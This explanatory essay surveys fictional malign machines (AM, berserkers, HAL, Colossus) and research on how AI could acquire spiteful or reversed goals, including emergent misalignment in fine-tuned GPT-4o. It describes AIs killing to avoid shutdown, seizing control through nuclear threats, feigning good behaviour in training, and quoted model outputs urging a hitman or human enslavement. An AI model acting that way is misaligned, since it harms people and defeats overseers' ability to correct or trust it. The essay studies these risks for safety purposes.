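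Ted is an unreliable witness. He insists AM has never tampered with his mind, and he believes the other four are plotting against him. But Ellison gave much the same explanation in a later interview, comparing AM to an unloved child. The wording changed between editions. In the magazine, people "allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it." In the book version quoted in LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, AM could do nothing with its "creativity", which makes it sound more like a frustrated artist.

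AM has no practical use for its captives. Ted says it keeps them to punish them forever, which will never reduce its hatred but will keep it "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man." None of the five knows why AM chose them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the 1995 video game *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which Ellison helped design, describes this as the game's central question.

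AM tortures humans out of revenge, and the punishment comes to resemble what it blames them for. At the end of the story, AM leaves Ted's mind intact but turns his body into a soft, mouthless lump that can do almost nothing. LitCharts connects this with AM's own condition, since Ted can now think and wish but has no power to act.

AM fills a planet, but people built much of it to fight their war, and the story gives no sign that AM has expanded to cause more suffering. It even destroys parts of itself that are no longer productive, and its five captives walk through a valley of rusting computer banks. Their bodies use about as much energy as sunlight delivers to four square metres of land. AM uses far more than this on spectacle, including a hurricane and a bird with a head the size of a mansion, but it could torment people without any of that.

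At the end of the story, Ted realizes that AM has left the captives a way to kill one another. He and Ellen, the only woman, kill the other three with spears of ice, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot revive them. It puts all its effort into tormenting Ted, and distorts his sense of time until it takes him ten months to say the word "now". If he experiences ten months in the half-second the word normally takes, an hour feels like about 6,000 years. AM can therefore multiply his suffering without using more matter.

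AM wants revenge on humanity and takes it on the few humans it has left, so it resembles the jailer in the table of attitudes and appetites. Despite its enormous hatred, it needs only one victim. It never appears to try to replace the people it killed with new victims, as an agent that wanted as much suffering as possible would have done.

### Machines that want all life to end

Fred Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963) introduced the berserkers, automatic warships left over from a war between unknown alien empires. A single berserker can reduce the surface of a planet to dust and steam in two days. It may wait, negotiate or play games, but its ultimate aim is to destroy every living thing it meets, because that was "the basic command given it by the ancient warlords."

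Later stories explain that a species called the Builders made the berserkers to exterminate its enemies, the Red Race. The Builders either forgot to exempt themselves or lost the safeguard through a malfunction, and the berserkers wiped them out too. The surviving berserkers' only remaining goal is to destroy all life.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* calls Fred Saberhagen's berserkers "implacably life-hating machines", though in the first story their war is "unconscious". On either description, a berserker is not a sadist, because it gains nothing from its victims' pain. The berserker in the first story learned human speech from prisoners, and the commander who fights it sees no reason to think it kept them alive afterwards. A berserker's goal is to destroy all life, so it would sterilize a planet inhabited only by bacteria. Taken literally, the same goal would give it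 no reason to harm a conscious computer that stayed out of its way.

Berserkers spread because their victims could be anywhere. If a billion planets had life and each took two days to destroy, one machine would need about 5.5 million years, excluding travel, while a thousand machines would need 5,500. The berserkers have automated bases that build more of them, and they have a use for raw materials as long as there is life left to destroy. They sometimes spare humans who help them, known as "goodlife", because collaborators are useful.

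In Saberhagen's *Some Events at the Templar Radiant* (1979), a scientist named Sabel reconnects parts of a wrecked berserker's brain and asks it for astronomical records. It offers some kinds of information in return for lives to destroy. Sabel brings it a laboratory animal, but it refuses to trade for anything less than a human life. He then has his computers look for a way to disable the berserker's lethal purpose without damaging its memory or ability to calculate. He assumes that a machine's intelligence and its goal are separable, much as the orthogonality thesis implies.

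Other writers have given similar machines different motives. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces such machines back to Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), in which an ancient doomsday machine has orders to wipe out organic life. The Inhibitors in Alastair Reynolds's novels follow a very long-term plan that may be benevolent. The Architects in Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Shards of Earth* (2021) reshape inhabited planets without caring what happens to the inhabitants. Victims could not infer these motives from the destruction alone.

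### Conquest and secret punishment

The Blight is a superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature allow minds far beyond the human level only in the outer reaches of the galaxy. Human researchers there open a five-billion-year-old archive and unknowingly awaken the Blight, which has lain dormant inside. It escapes their control, kills other superintelligences and takes over whole civilizations, turning their people into its agents.

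The Blight's attitude to other minds is hard to determine because the novel shows its actions in much more detail than its ultimate goals. The Blight treats people as equipment, and it hunts a ship carrying the one thing capable of stopping it. A paperclip maximizer that found people more useful alive than dead might do the same. The Blight wants to control more and more minds, but the plot would work just as well if it had no wish to hurt them.

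This weapon, called Countermeasure, destroys the Blight by expanding the region where advanced minds and technologies cannot function, which also ruins many civilizations uninvolved in the conflict. Readers therefore can't infer from the scale of the harm whether the machine responsible was malicious.

Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996) features a superintelligence that is malicious but has no desire to expand. The novel belongs to a series about the Culture, a wealthy interstellar society organized and protected by benevolent superintelligences called Minds. Minds also run the Culture's ships, and one ship, the *Grey Area*, investigates atrocities by reading people's memories without their permission. It finds an old man who took part in a genocide and makes him experience what the victims went through.

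The *Grey Area* wants nothing from the old man and has no use for more territory. It already has the equipment it needs, and it harms only people it has found guilty. It punishes the man inside his own mind, which is not an obvious way to deter anyone else. The other Minds consider mind-reading a serious violation and shun the ship for it. These details suggest that the ship wants the guilty to suffer as an end in itself, which would make it a sadist in the broad sense that includes a vengeful judge. It may also want murderers to understand what they did, but it chooses to teach them through pain.

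The *Grey Area* is easier to sympathize with than AM because it checks the facts and chooses its targets narrowly. But its restraint depends on its judgement of who is guilty. AM also believes it is punishing wrongdoers, and it holds five individuals responsible for what humanity did to it.

### Machines that kill for another purpose

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on its ship. HAL reports a fault that the crew cannot find, then reads the lips of two astronauts as they privately discuss disconnecting it, and the killings follow. The film leaves some doubt about what went wrong. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explains in his novels that HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but its superiors ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. This conflict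 made HAL malfunction, and it then killed to avoid disconnection.

HAL kills crew members only because they threaten it or its mission. It doesn't prolong their suffering, and it kills three of them while they are in hibernation. It doesn't want more ships or computing power. It resists disconnection for much the same reason that the coffee-fetching robot avoids trucks, although Clarke also gives it something like a fear of death.

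In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America gives a computer called Colossus permanent control of its nuclear weapons, because the government expects an unemotional machine to keep the peace more reliably than people. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and begins exchanging ideas with it. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other side's territory. The computers agree to shoot down the missiles once the governments restore the connection, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

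Colossus then takes control of the world. When technicians secretly try to disable the missiles, it detonates the warhead they are tampering with and destroys Los Angeles. Its threats have an obvious purpose, even though it looks vengeful, because a government that has lost one city will be more careful about risking another. Colossus also plans to improve humanity, and it tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that people will come to respect and even love it.

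Colossus wants more resources, but its first project in the novel is modest. It orders the evacuation of the Isle of Wight so that people can build a more advanced computer there. Its use of threats makes it closer to an extortionist than to AM. Colossus would have no reason to fire another missile if people fully obeyed it, whereas AM's captives could not end their torment by obeying.

### Whether the hatred is only human

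One objection to such stories is that they give a machine a human emotion it has no reason to feel. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde raises it in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. She accepts that machines could be conscious but asks where AM's emotions come from. People pursue pleasure and avoid pain, while a conscious machine without programmed emotions might not feel like doing anything. In stories, feelings and motives often follow automatically from self-awareness, but she thinks it at least as plausible that self-awareness alone would lead to no action.

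Yudkowsky made a related criticism in his 2008 chapter. He recalled magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carried off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. It would be the same kind of mistake to infer that a confined computer would hate its jailer because a human prisoner would.

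Drama also favours machines that speak and leave survivors. A superintelligence that killed everyone in an afternoon would leave nobody to narrate, and one that never spoke would be a dull villain. Ellison needs AM to keep Ted alive, and Jones needs Colossus to argue with Forbin. Saberhagen has to explain why a berserker that could destroy his hero's ship does not do so at once, so he gives it a random element that makes its tactics unpredictable. Fiction therefore probably overrepresents machines that talk, gloat and take prisoners. The number of such stories is not evidence of how common tormentors would be in reality.

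The objection is weaker as an argument that machines cannot have malign goals. A machine can pursue a goal without emotions, as Stockfish does when it plays to win. Saberhagen includes an even simpler example in his first berserker story. The berserker has a weapon that prevents human and electronic brains from planning, and it proposes a simplified game of checkers to test whether the weapon is working. Its opponent, Del Murray, has taught his pet to play using a couple of hundred small boxes. Each box shows a position and contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The animal draws a bead without looking and makes the matching move. After a loss, it throws away the beads it used.

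After a few hours, the bad moves are gone and every game ends in a draw. The boxes have no feelings about winning, but together they become very good at not losing. So Martinez-Conde is right that consciousness alone would not supply a motive, but a command or training method could supply one without emotions. The important question about each fictional machine is whether the cause of its behaviour could operate without a human emotional history.

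| Machine | Cause given in the story | Does it depend on human-like emotions? |
|---|---|---|
| Berserkers | A command from their builders | No |
| Colossus | A duty to prevent war, with control of nuclear weapons | No |
| HAL 9000 | Conflicting instructions and the threat of disconnection | Only if fear of death was essential |
| The Blight | Not fully explained | Conquest alone would not require them |
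| *Grey Area* | A belief that the guilty deserve to suffer | Not necessarily, but it needs an idea of what people deserve |
| AM | Rage at being trapped | Yes |

The berserkers have the most convincing malign goal because its cause is ordinary, in that somebody wanted a terrible thing done and built a machine to do it. The *Grey Area* is a less certain case. Its makers might have given it a desire for retribution along with its concern for victims, or it might have developed that desire while studying atrocities. Both explanations are conceivable, but great intelligence does not by itself imply a desire for retribution.

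Ted's explanation of AM borrows most from human psychology. He refers to the "innate loathing that all machines had always held" for their makers, which assumes the hatred he is trying to explain. He also suggests that AM was frustrated, but confinement can frustrate an agent only if it prevents something the agent wants. Stockfish, for example, has no goal that requires leaving the chessboard. A military computer might want to extend its reach to win a war, but its task would give it no reason to want to wonder or belong.

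Even a frustrated machine would not necessarily want revenge. If AM wanted to escape its limits, it would have reason to work on new hardware, but none to spend a century tormenting five people who cannot help it. Humans may have evolved a desire for revenge because it deters others from harming them, but AM did not evolve and has nobody left to deter.

Ellison's plot also contains a more mechanical explanation for the killing, which Ted does not develop. AM began as three computers, each meant to defeat the other two computers' countries. If the combined machine kept all three sets of targets, it would count the people of all three countries as enemies without having to become angry. Extending the killing to the rest of the world would take a further error, perhaps like the one that made the berserkers turn on the Builders.

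This could explain why AM killed nearly everyone, but not why it saved five people to torture. To want that, it would need a goal that counted an enemy's suffering as a success, and there is no mention in the story of anyone giving it one. A machine that learned from human writing might pick up the desire for revenge from people, much as Ellison borrowed it from them for AM.

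## How an artificial agent could acquire a malign goal

Training can give an AI goals that its developers did not choose, so an AI could come to hate people even though few developers would knowingly build one that did. In Ellison's story, too, nobody gives AM its hatred. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. It could reward spite because spite makes an agent's threats more believable, or because spite directly raises the agent's score. The agent could also learn spite by imitating people or by applying a lesson from training too widely. Apart from training, a coding error could reverse a good goal, or a cruel person could choose a bad one.

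An agent could also learn to harm others only as a means to a high score. Macé and colleagues focus on spite because agents tend to protect their goals, so a spiteful goal could outlast the training that produced it.

### Spite that makes threats believable

Suppose developers train a population of agents on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, it gets 1 point and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing. The developers copy the agents with high scores and delete those with low ones.

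An ordinary agent cares only about its own points, so it will swerve if it is sure that its opponent won't. A spiteful agent might subtract half of its opponent's points from its own. If it swerves and the opponent keeps going, it gets 1 point and the opponent gets 4, which it values at 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. It values a crash at 0, so it would rather crash. It also prefers to keep going if the opponent swerves. An ordinary opponent that recognizes this will always give way.

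Two ordinary agents have no such certainty about each other. In equilibrium each swerves half the time, and they average 2 points. A lone spiteful agent averages 4, so the developers copy it. But two spiteful agents always crash, which makes spite less profitable as it spreads. If *s* is the share of spiteful agents, the average scores are

spiteful: 4(1 − *s*)

ordinary: 2(1 − *s*) + *s* = 2 − *s*

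These are equal when *s* is 2/3. Spiteful agents would therefore spread until they made up two thirds of the population, and the average score would fall from 2 to 4/3.

The example works only if agents can recognize spite in one another. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour preferences about others' welfare when nobody can observe those preferences. An agent that followed a fixed rule never to swerve would score as well as the spiteful one. Training on games like Chicken therefore selects for stubbornness, of which spite is only one possible form.

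### Scores that depend on beating others

Spite can also improve an agent's position without changing how anyone else behaves. Suppose agent A has 10 points and agent B has 11, and A can give up 2 points to destroy 5 of B's. Sabotage would leave A ahead by 8 to 6. A would then survive if developers keep only the agent with the higher score, but not if they keep every agent with at least 10 points. When selection depends only on the difference between two scores, an agent gains by harming its rival whenever the rival loses more points than it does.

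In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) studied how this could affect a whole population, using a standard model in which "Hawks" and "Doves" compete for a resource worth 1. Two Doves get 1/2 each, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and average −1/2 each. Evolutionary models usually compare each type's average payoff with the population's, and for this game they predict that the population will settle at half Hawks and half Doves. Morgan and Steiglitz instead let the result of each contest determine which animal replaced the other.

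When 80% of the population are Hawks, Doves do better on average, getting 0.1 to the Hawks' −0.2. But whenever the two meet, the Hawk gets 1 and the Dove 0, so the Hawk replaces the Dove. The Hawks eventually take over, although they then average −0.5. Morgan and Steiglitz also simulated mixtures of the two rules in a population of 1,000, using a resource worth 0.4 and a loss of 0.6 from fighting. The number of Hawks settled at 667 when individual contests had no weight, 815 when they had a weight of 10%, and 1,000 at 20%.

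Biologists disagree about whether this kind of harm is spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that indiscriminate harm evolves only when it benefits the animal inflicting it, by reducing the competition its offspring face. They call such harm selfish, because they count harm as spite only if it reduces the animal's own reproduction overall. Macé and colleagues instead define spite by what an agent wants. Because wanting to harm rivals can benefit an agent, selection could favour that desire. But an agent that wanted only to win would do equally well, and would have no reason to hurt anyone once the contest was over.

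In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so an agent that wants to win makes exactly the same moves as an agent that wants its opponent to lose. Their behaviour would differ only in situations where both sides could gain.

Researchers already train language models on such games because it improves the models' reasoning. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to write 26 new two-player games, added three existing ones, and expanded the set into 336 variants. A small model first learned from a larger model's games and then played against itself, receiving 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. Placing marks on a grid is very different from cruelty, and many people play chess all their lives without wishing their opponents ill. The danger would be greater if agents competed in realistic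 settings where they could win by damaging each other.

### Learning from vengeful people

Suppose developers train an AI to negotiate by imitating records of human negotiators. In the records, people who discover the other side cheated them cancel a profitable deal 60% of the time, just to get even. An AI that imitates them accurately will do the same. Wanting revenge is one way to produce this behaviour, so training could favour an AI that wanted it. An AI that learned from people's ratings could acquire the same desire if the raters approved of harsh punishments.

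An AI that learned from human behavior would have many examples of spite to learn from. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spiteful actions as rare in animals but "surprisingly common in humans". Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI could therefore learn to treat others as rivals even from people who bear no ill will.

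This route would require less to go wrong than the game of Chicken, because developers already train AIs on large amounts of human writing and feedback. But people also forgive each other and disapprove of cruelty, and an AI would learn from that too. An AI could also reproduce vengeful behaviour without wanting revenge, as an actor can.

### Punishments that training never tests

An agent may have learned a terrible response to a situation that never arose in training. Suppose two agents work together for many rounds. Each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if neither does, while an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 4. One agent has learned to punish cheating by never cooperating again, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Another agent, after being cheated, would refuse to cooperate for one round and then forgive.

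A forgiving agent and an unforgiving one can both deter a partner that thinks ahead by threatening to punish cheating, so nobody cheats and both agents score 3 points in every round. Training gives no feedback on the punishments because neither agent ever carries one out. After training, a misunderstanding leads a partner to cheat once. Over the next 100 rounds, the forgiving agent punishes for one round and earns 1 + 99 × 3 = 298 points, while the unforgiving agent punishes in every round and earns 100.

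Macé and colleagues suggest that training might even favour a desire to hurt cheaters, because such a desire is simpler than working out which punishment would do the most good. Human vengeance can also go well beyond deterrence, as in belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment.

Developers could reduce this risk by making agents sometimes cheat by accident during training, so that agents that punished cheating excessively would score lower. But developers would have to anticipate what an AI might count as cheating, since an unforgiving superintelligence might regard an attempt to switch it off as a betrayal.

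### Untidy motives

An AI might also do something like human evil without having a settled goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" agents, which pursue a consistent goal in every situation, from "messy" ones, whose motives vary with the situation. People are messy, yet they have organized genocides. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, wanted a self-sufficient farming country but made city dwellers who had never farmed grow rice. They also killed huge numbers of supposed enemies, and about a quarter of the population died. An AI could conceivably be consistent enough to organize an atrocity but too inconsistent to see that it served no sensible purpose.

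We shouldn't assume that only agents with consistent goals are dangerous, but inconsistency does little to explain where cruelty would come from. Inconsistent motives could just as easily make an agent abandon a persecution as start one. The Khmer Rouge already believed that their victims were enemies, and an AI would need some source for a similar belief or hatred. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could come from training in which groups of agents compete for scarce resources and developers select the most successful groups.

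### Making spite less likely

Most of the remedies Macé and colleagues propose address possible causes of spite. Developers could judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, leave out games like Chicken, and replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove vindictive examples from human data, or instruct the people who provide demonstrations. They could also search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict, and penalize any spiteful responses to them.

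Another remedy is to reward agents for benefiting others. If A's reward were its own score plus half of B's, spending 2 points to destroy 5 of B's would reduce A's reward by 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5.

These changes could backfire or have other drawbacks. Avoiding zero-sum games would remove training that improves reasoning, and could interfere with Debate, a proposed safety method in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. An AI that never punished anyone could not deter attacks, and rivals might offer a less spiteful AI worse deals.

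Developers would also need a way to tell whether the changes had worked. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models choices between allocations of points. For example, a model could take 5 points and give another model 7, or take 4 and give the other model 1. Some models gave up points to reduce a rival's advantage, while others took as many points as they could. But the researchers also told the models whether they were ahead or behind, so a model might have accepted fewer points because it thought its task was to win.

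The remedies matter most if developers fail to give an AI good goals, but it is unclear whether they could then still make it less spiteful. Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training might shape goals. In the first, early motives become a lasting goal, and the AI then behaves well in training only to get through it. Developers would have to predict which motives their methods produce and what those motives will turn into. In the second, the early stages matter little, and the result depends on the scoring rule and the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to find. A less competitive scoring rule could then help, but only if the AI adopted the goal implied by the rule. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can make an AI less spiteful, but think some of the changes may be easy enough to be worth making anyway.

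### One reversed sign

An AI with thoroughly good values could also be dangerously close to one with the worst values imaginable. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses *V* for a function that represents human values exactly. An AI that maximized *V* would bring about the best future it could, while one that maximized −*V* would bring about the worst. The two could have identical knowledge and differ by a single minus sign. Reversing the paperclip maximizer's goal would be much less serious, since the machine would only want as few paperclips as possible.

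Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of several continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The researchers used its predictions as a reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing:

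R = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the text, and β sets the size of the penalty.

While the researchers were revising their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty for unnatural text would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out there. The model was in effect maximizing

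−*r* − β log(π/ρ)

The model therefore wrote natural-sounding text that would get the lowest possible ratings from people. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, as workers at Toyota can stop production by pulling a cord.

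GPT-2 was not a malign agent, since it was only continuing short passages and had no plans for the world. But the accident shows that reversing a reward can make a system skilfully pursue the opposite goal. The model wrote explicit text because the raters had marked such text lowest, so the effect of a reversal depends on which outcomes people have trained the system to score lowest.

Reversals can also be partial and hard to detect. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model, which scores an AI's answers during training, on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or money. They labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. Before this training, the model never preferred the harmful answer in 799 test pairs from eight subjects. Afterwards, the version trained on medicine preferred it in 88% of pairs and the version trained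 on money in 98%, although most of the pairs concerned other subjects, such as law and home safety. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task has much broader effects.

The retrained models' scores on a standard benchmark fell by only about 5 points, so developers who downloaded one might not notice anything wrong. But the reversal was far from complete. On more open-ended questions, including one about what the AI would do if it ruled the world, one version preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time and the other 37%.

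Scattered labelling mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and random errors reverse one label in five. A still receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the preference reverses only when errors affect more than half of them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call reversed labels "ubiquitous" in human feedback and propose a training method that estimates the chance of reversal separately for each example. Separate estimates matter because errors that are rare overall could still affect most of the labels on one topic.

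### Keeping a design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would cause such outcomes. The design of any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably close to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. But few designs would produce fates worse than death, so staying far from all of them is feasible. This would also help against extortion, because an extortionist could use an AI's full representation of *V* to find the most effective threat.

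One remedy he considers is a decoy, *W*, which makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome by the AI's standards. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. The table gives invented values to three outcomes.

| Outcome | *V* | *W* | Intended goal: *V* + *W* | Everything reversed: −*V* − *W* | Only *V* reversed: −*V* + *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
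| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies and the AI fills the universe with the papers | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| The AI torments people | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |

If an error reverses the whole function, the AI makes papers, which is no worse than making paperclips. But if the error reverses only *V*, the AI torments people, and the decoy doesn't prevent this. This could happen if *V* came from a reward model with reversed ratings and the developers had added *W* separately.

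Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for another reason. The AI would realize that nobody would ever make the papers if its goal did not mention them, so it would leave *W* out when it built a successor. He suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, and weighting *W* so that the AI spends only a little effort preventing it. That might keep the AI from deleting *W*, but it would not help if an error reversed *V* alone.

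To guard against a sign error, Armstrong has suggested multiplying the AI's utility function by a trivial term instead of adding one. Suppose *U* scores each possible world from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and *X* is a trivial variable that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximizes *X* × *U* sets *X* to 1 and makes *U* as high as possible. If an error makes it minimize the product, it sets *X* to −1 but still makes *U* as high as possible. But if the AI learns 1 − *U* instead of *U* because its ratings were reversed, it will seek the worst world whether it maximizes or minimizes the product.

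Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to avoid giving an early AI a full representation of human values. Such an AI would perform limited tasks and avoid any effects on the world that its operators had not approved. The people labelling its examples would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. An AI with its goal reversed might still kill everyone, but the goal would not contain the information needed to single out torture. The remedy also works for partial reversals, but the AI could not pursue human values in general. It would be hard to apply to language models, which learn a great deal about suffering from human writing, although learning about suffering does not by itself give a model a goal that refers to it.

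Such a catastrophe would require a detailed representation of human values, a sign error that reversed those values, and a failure to notice the error before the AI became too powerful to stop. Many other sign errors would simply make an AI useless. If developers accidentally penalized an AI for trying new strategies, for example, it might never learn much. Error-correcting memory and routine tests should catch some of the remaining errors, but the GPT-2 accident shows that researchers can miss even an obvious reversal during training.

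### Cruel people with obedient machines

An AI could acquire a malign goal without any technical failure if the person in charge of it wants something terrible. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point to dictators who seem to have enjoyed cruelty. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had films made of the executions of people who had plotted to kill him. Such rulers have needed other people's cooperation and have eventually died, but Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced AI could give a ruler like this digital immortality and permanent control of the world, with nobody left to restrain him.

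A sadist could give an AI his own desire to see his enemies suffer, and the AI could continue tormenting them after he died or changed his mind. An AI that only obeyed him would not have a malign goal of its own, and would stop if he told it to. A digital copy of a cruel person's brain would also be cruel. Developers could also pass on their values less deliberately, for example by approving of threats when they gave an AI feedback.

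Better methods for controlling AI would make deliberate cruelty easier, because they would work for cruel people too. Such a person would still have to gain control of a powerful AI. Althaus and Baumann think people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among political and business leaders, but they describe the evidence linking such leaders to long-term risks as fairly weak.

They propose developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, and using them to screen anyone who would have great influence over an AI. People can easily lie on questionnaires, and charming people can fool their colleagues. Brain scans might be harder to deceive, but would require much more research. Governments could also misuse the tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

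Even a fairly accurate, honestly run test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test detects 90% of them but flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 innocent ones. Althaus and Baumann also mention that a jury or parliament could provide the human feedback that shapes an AI. If its members had to agree, an undetected sadist could not choose the AI's goals alone.

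## Malice in language models and the influence of stories about evil machines

Language models can start to sound malicious after training on examples that contain no threats, insults or violence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case of emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary coding request with code that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the text pointed out the flaw. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the system alter the copy.

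The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected, but it also became hostile in conversations unrelated to code. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When another asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world.

Betley and colleagues repeatedly asked the model eight questions of this kind. They used GPT-4o to rate how harmful each answer was and to discard incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was roughly 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

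Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause.

| Training examples | Possible cause tested | Similar broad hostility? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any training on code | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | The code itself | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Loss of the habit of refusing | No |

The model that learned to comply with harmful requests did not become hostile to ordinary users. The models that learned to write insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model's behavior depends on the intention its training examples imply. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, while someone who writes the same flaw for a security class does not.

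They also produced the effect by fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, and it often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these sequences. This model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had a format similar to the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction had almost no such effect.

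Another experiment tested whether the hostility was a side effect of the training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a web application template. The base model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers were hard to classify. For example, code that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as a security flaw or a hostile message.

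Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment, at rates of up to 40%, after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. According to follow-up work that Betley and colleagues cite, insecure code causes this misalignment only if it makes up at least 75% of the training examples, and a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduces it.

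### A malign goal or a hostile voice

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the study, with replies from Betley and colleagues, as a *Peer Review File*. Referee 1 noted that most research on AI risk concerns models that might harm people for instrumental reasons, such as survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers mentioned such reasons, but others expressed misanthropy "as a *terminal* value", for example by declaring pleasure in human suffering. The referee considered this an important and understudied kind of misalignment, and regretted that the paper did not discuss it separately.

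If the referee is right, the models had something like sadism as Macé and colleagues define it. Betley and colleagues agreed that there was "plenty of evidence" of models misbehaving for its own sake. But they were unwilling to conclude that the models had malign goals, and in the published paper they call the behaviour "non-goal-directed".

One of their reasons was that the models behaved much the same whether the prompt contained "you get points" or "you lose points". This shows that the models were not trying to earn points, but it doesn't rule out a malign goal, because an agent that wanted to hurt people as an end in itself would also ignore the points. Their other reason is more persuasive. The misbehaviour ranged from praise of Nazis to dangerous remedies for boredom, and no single objective seemed to connect it.

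Referee 2 even doubted that the models had learned a hostile character. Only a minority of the answers were hostile, and the referee thought they appeared mainly at settings that make a model's choice of words more random. On 48 further questions, which Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The referee also objected to saying that a model "perceives" an intention to deceive, since a request that mentions a security class might simply steer the model towards harmless text.

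Betley and colleagues replied that the hostility persisted at less random settings and that GPT-4.1 showed it at much higher rates on the 48 questions. These replies establish that the effect is real but don't explain its cause. Referee 2 still had substantial reservations after the first revision, while Referee 1 recommended publication.

To find out whether a model has a malign goal, researchers would have to distinguish between sounding cruel and causing harm. Suppose a model can either insult a user, who will laugh it off, or politely recommend a medicine that will make the user ill. A model that wants people to suffer will recommend the medicine, while one that has only learned to sound like a villain will probably choose the insult. The table lists this test and three others.

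| Test | An agent that wants people to suffer | A model that only voices hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness would do more damage than an insult | Is polite | Is insulting |
| Causing harm has a cost | Accepts the cost if the harm is great enough | Shows no consistent pattern |
| Someone blocks its first attempt | Looks for another way | Often drops the matter |
| The format of the question changes | Still aims at harm | May become friendly |

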